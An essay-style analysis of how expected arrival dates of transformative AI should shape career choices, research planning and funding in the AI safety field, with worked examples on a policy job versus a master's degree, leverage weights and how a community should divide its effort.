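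According to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures, AI already does much of the research people assign to it. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

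These figures describe work that the companies wanted done and could specify. They make a fairly high q plausible for a project that its authors can divide into well-defined tasks, provided someone wants to run it. They are little help in estimating q for theoretical work whose question is still unclear.

AI may not need human direction for much longer. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and had various models suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, rated the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 above the human's choice 51% of the time, and those of the best model from April 2026 64% of the time. The test is unfair to people because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had made poor decisions, but the improvement between models still matters.

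Unfinished research is most useful when AI can continue it but couldn't have found the direction alone. Even if AI could find it, people might still want a direction they had chosen themselves, because they could not yet trust the AI to choose one.

### What to finish first

People who expect AI soon should therefore arrange a long project so that others can continue it at any point. Suppose only the researchers developing a theoretical agenda understand it, so that q is 0.1 and s is 0.2. If S, their chance of finishing the theory themselves, is 0.1, the agenda is worth about 0.12v. If they could raise q to 0.4 and s to 0.5 by writing out precise questions and a way to check the answers, it would be worth 0.28v. Even if the writing took so long that it halved S, the agenda would still be worth 0.24v.

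If S is 0.5, the same change raises the value only from 0.51v to 0.60v, and it is worth making only if it leaves at least a 39% chance of finishing in time.

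## A worked career choice, and how to divide work among people

A single career choice can depend on most of the quantities introduced so far. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, works through one in *Timelines to what?* (June 2026). In his example, someone can either start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year than if they had gone straight into the job. This advantage lasts until the end of 2036, when the rest of their CV will matter more.

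If this person's median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033 and they treat it as a deadline, the two options tie. The job gives them seven years of work, and the degree gives them five years, each worth 1.4 years in the job.

Weighting each year of work by the survival probability breaks the tie. Under Toby Ord's forecast, the job is worth 7.9 years of work up to the end of 2036 and the degree is worth 8.4. Under Ryan Greenblatt's, the job is worth 5.4 and the degree is worth 5.1. Levin's own version uses four-year periods, and the degree comes out barely ahead.

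Levin doubts that the arrival of some capability is the right thing to forecast, because people will make many of the decisions that shape AI's effects in the years before and after it, and have probably made some already. He asks instead when the most important decisions will come. Greenblatt places 15%, 25% and 20% of them in the three periods up to 2036, and 40% later. This is much later than his forecast for AI itself. He thinks there is an even chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031, but by his shares only about 29% of the important decisions will have been made by then.

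Someone who takes the job can influence decisions in all three periods up to 2036, which gives 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60. Someone who takes the degree misses the first period but does 40% better in the next two, which gives 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63. Decisions after 2036 don't affect the comparison, because the person does equally well there either way. Levin describes a more decisive win for the degree, but if the percentages are read directly, it leads by only 5%.

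### How leverage reverses the answer

Levin then applies his leverage weights, which allow for neglectedness and better aim, and calls the result "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage weight | Share after weighting | Job | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
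| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | no difference | no difference |
| Total to 2036 | | | | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The job now wins easily. The degree would have to double the person's effectiveness, instead of adding 40%, to break even.

The weights rest on a survey that asked a slightly different question, although Levin thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. It is therefore more useful to know how wrong the weights can be before the answer changes. The job is better when

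early weight × early share > boost from the degree × share in 2029–2036

With these figures, the right side is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, so the job is the better choice if the early weight is above 0.18 / 0.15 = 1.2. Levin's weight of 3 could be more than double the correct value without changing the decision. With a weight of 3, the job is better if more than 6% of the important decisions come before 2029.

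A weight of 3 is probably too high for this choice. Levin notes that a master's degree is a fairly flexible investment, because a graduate can still decide in 2029 what to work on, whereas research aimed at a late world has to rely on guesses made now about what that world will be like. Part of the weight reflects better aim, which researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed in 2015 was worth a factor of 1.5. Dividing by that factor lowers the weight to 2, which makes the job about 19% better than the degree instead of 43%.

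The calculation's larger weakness is that it assumes a new recruit influences important decisions from the first day. The job's whole advantage comes from its first two years, so if anyone's work takes two years to affect a decision, neither option can affect decisions before 2029, and the two tie at about 0.44. An applicant should therefore ask people who have held the job what they had changed by the end of their second year.

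A third option is to take the job now and the degree in 2029. This gives 0.44 for the first two years, nothing for the next two, and another 0.44 for 2031–2036. The total is 0.88, practically the same as never taking the degree and far better than taking it now. The person could also put off the decision until 2029, when they would know more about AI and whether they liked policy work. Levin does not tell everyone to avoid master's degrees, but he is on a four-year leave from his own and will probably not go back.

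### Why people with the same forecasts should choose differently

Levin's example assumes that a person's effectiveness stays the same over time, apart from the boost, which is true of few people. He gives the two years before 2029 the same total weight as the following eight, so the degree is better whenever the boost is larger than what the person would achieve in the early years. Someone who would be only 30% as effective in their first two years as later on should take the degree, because it adds 40%, while an experienced civil servant who could do the job well at once should skip it.

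Delaney makes the same point about whole careers. People who already work at leading AI developers or in key government posts should focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on later arrival, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Where someone has influence also matters. Delaney expects work on American government policy to be useful almost whenever AI arrives, but work on Chinese domestic policy or the policies of middle powers to matter more if AI arrives later. So a Canadian official and an American one with the same forecasts may reasonably plan for different decades.

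Suppose an engineer at an AI company could do 10 units of good in an early world or 6 in a late one, and a student could do 2 or 5. Suppose also that early and late worlds are equally likely.

| Plan | Good done if AI comes early | Good done if AI comes late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aim at early worlds | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Both aim at late worlds | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Each divides their time equally | 6 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
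| Engineer aims at early worlds, student at late ones | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The last plan is best whenever the chance of an early world is between about 38% and 71%, so the engineer and the student could disagree considerably about timelines and still follow it. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause frontier AI development, complains in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts do not affect what anyone with a strong plan should do. That is true within this range. But someone who accepts Ord's 1 in 5 chance of an early world should advise the engineer to aim at late worlds too, so large differences between forecasts still matter.

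People seem to think too little about what they are good at. Levin has noticed that his career conversations often become most helpful when someone asks about the person's strengths and weaknesses, or what kinds of work they have enjoyed. In a couple of conversations, nobody asked for more than 20 minutes, and the discussion that followed made more progress than everything before it. He suggests this may be because people in effective altruism have already thought hard about which job would do more good if they did it well.

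A person's skills can also matter more than their position. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that many new hires at large technical and policy organisations would do more good by founding or helping to lead a group that brings people into the field. Such work suits people who are entrepreneurial, sociable, well organised or good at explaining things. The grantmaker interviewed Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who was unsure how many of the new hires could do this work but thought that those who could should strongly consider it.

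A donor can divide money among many projects, but a worker usually has to choose one. In its 2026 hiring announcement, Coefficient Giving said that people, not funding, were its main bottleneck. Each of its grantmakers is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how, as timelines shortened, one funder put more effort into finding founders for projects that nobody had applied to run. This is a reason for anyone who could already do such work to start soon. But a new grantmaker adds much less than $10 million a year in value, because colleagues would have made some of the same grants.

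Early money can matter a lot to a young organisation. *When you donate can matter more than where* estimates that the research group Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. Timaeus later joined a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million. If Timaeus deserves credit for a fifth of that, its early donors got a "return" of 53 times. This figure measures later fundraising rather than good done, and it comes from a group chosen because it had succeeded. If 52 similar groups had returned nothing, the average return across all 53 would have been 1. A donor can support many such groups and accept that some will fail, but a founder can't spread the risk and so has more reason to examine the one group they would be joining.

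### Does the field neglect slow work?

Ord thinks governments, academics and the rest of society do too little to prepare for an early arrival, but he sees the opposite danger among people who already work on AI risk. In his essay for Forethought, he says they are hedging strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it. His evidence is that he hears many more pleas for very urgent work than for slow work. He suspects they underrate projects that take five or more years. He wants funders, career advisers and movement builders to look at the community's work as a whole and make sure it includes several things that would help a great deal if there is more time.

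Ord guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to produce results would stay the best about half the time. Greenblatt's view of when the important decisions will come offers another check on this guess. On that view, a five-year project that begins at the end of 2026 would be ready for about 66% of those decisions, and a ten-year project for 40%. The five-year project therefore has to be 1.5 times as good as an immediate project with equally lasting effects, and the ten-year project 2.5 times as good. Many people's best options are that much better than their second best, so Ord's guess looks reasonable.

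It looks less reasonable after Levin's weighting, which leaves 38% of the adjusted importance for the five-year project and 13% for the ten-year one. The five-year project would have to be 2.6 times as good as the immediate one, and the ten-year project 7.8 times as good. Some five-year projects could still be that good, but very few people have a ten-year project almost eight times as good as anything they could do now, unless it would build a movement or field that keeps growing.

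Even people who have thought carefully about timelines disagree about what the field is doing. Ord admits that the full range of work is hard to know. Levin is not sure that the field is far from the division of work his weighted percentages imply. A commenter on Ord's essay thinks the field hedges badly against early AI, with too much work on alignment compared with work on slowing AI down. The commenter has also seen practically no research on how to solve other AI problems if AI comes soon. On that view, a paper on an urgent subject can still depend on having plenty of time, so counting such papers would overstate how well prepared the field is.

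None of the three gives figures, but funding offers some clues. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, to $351 million, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. In 2025 it set up a team to look for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. Its other AI teams work by subject and hedge across timelines. Creating the new team shows that the funder takes early worlds seriously, but the announcements do not give the team's budget, so the amount it spends on them is unclear.

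Spending on capacity building is the closest we have to a separate figure for slow work. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had 11 staff, a third of its AI grantmaking capacity, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. If all of that was part of the $351 million, it was over 40% of the total, and the total would be hard to describe as a bet on early AI.

But training people is sometimes quick. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a man who received a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, but started Apollo, an AI safety organisation, only after a training programme in 2023. Another man met someone at a retreat who offered him a job teaching on a technical course, with three weeks to learn the material. Shlegeris thinks each year goes somewhat better because of capacity building from that year or the year before. Much of the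 $150 million could therefore help even if advanced AI arrives by 2029.

Slow theoretical research seems to get little attention, since so few of the safety papers Silva counted were about agent foundations. The field may therefore be spending a lot on training people and very little on slow research, and Ord and his critics could each be right about different parts of the field.

Delaney thinks it would be interesting to analyse how much effort goes towards each timeline. A reader of Delaney's post proposed a table with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Comparing these estimates with actual spending would show where leverage is high and few people are working. Funders could collect the spending data fairly easily by asking every applicant when they expect their work to be useful.

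### When a community should spread its effort

A community should spread people across projects because each additional person on a project tends to achieve less than the one before. Once enough people have joined the best project, the next person does more good somewhere else. If the thousandth person on a problem achieved as much as the first, the community should put everyone on whichever work had the highest expected value.

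Suppose a community has 1,000 people, and AI arrives at the end of either this period or a second one of equal length. Success is equally important in the early and late worlds, and each doubling of the total work for a world adds the same amount to the chance of success there. The community does the most good when the total work for each world is proportional to that world's probability.

With Ord's 1 in 5 chance of an early world, the late world should get four times as much work in total. But if AI comes late, all 1,000 people can spend the second period on late-world work. The community should therefore put 400 people on early-world work now and 600 on late-world work, which brings the late-world total to 1,600 over the two periods. This means 40% of today's effort should go to a world that is only 20% likely. If the community will double in size by the second period, the early world's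 share of today's effort rises to 60%. With Greenblatt's even odds, everyone should work on the early world now, even if the community stays the same size.

This assumes that late-world work loses nothing by waiting. A community that expects to need senior officials or a mature research field in the second period has to start some of that work now, regardless of how the calculation comes out for the rest.

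Levin's weighted percentages are a guide for the next person who joins the field, not for how to divide the whole field. They include neglectedness, which falls as people move into an area. If everyone responded to the 44% by working on the period before 2029, the weight of 3 would shrink, and once it fell below 1.2, the next applicant would do better to take the degree.

Risk aversion is a separate reason to depart from the plan with the highest expected value, and it does not always favour spreading out. In the next table, a community can do 100 units of good in total, with no diminishing returns. There is a 40% chance that AI comes early. Without the community's help, the world would be worth 0 if AI comes early and 100 if it comes late. The last column uses the cautious rule from Buchak's theory, which squares the chance of getting the better outcome.

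| Plan | World's value if AI comes early | World's value if AI comes late | Expected value | Value to a cautious planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on early worlds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half on each | 50 | 150 | 110 | 86 |
| Everyone on late worlds | 0 | 200 | 120 | 72 |

In this example, dividing people between early and late worlds is never the best plan. A planner who maximises expected value assigns everyone to research for late worlds, and a cautious planner assigns everyone to research for early ones because that guarantees a decent result. An even split guarantees only that the community will have made a difference, which is no reason to choose it if the goal is for the world to go well. A community that wants to justify dividing its people should therefore show that returns diminish, and give caution as a separate reason if it also wants to protect the worst worlds.

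### What to ask of a proposal

A funder or adviser can test a proposal by asking for a few numbers, which the right-hand column gives for the degree. The last row matters most when the other numbers are guesses, because it shows how far off a guess can be before the decision changes.

| Number the proposer should supply | For the degree |
|---|---|
| Payoff date, including the time other people need to adopt the work | January 2029, or 2031 if influence takes two years |
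| Date after which the work stops being useful | End of 2036 |
| Share of important decisions between those dates | 45%, or about 33% if influence takes two years |
| Good done in that time, relative to the best alternative | 1.4 times |
| What the alternative would achieve before the payoff date | Two years of work, while people make 15% of the important decisions |
| Leverage weight for each period, counting neglectedness, aim and risk only once | 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 |
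| Share of the work's value lost by starting two years later | 28% |
| Value of the least certain number at which the decision changes | An early weight of 1.2 |
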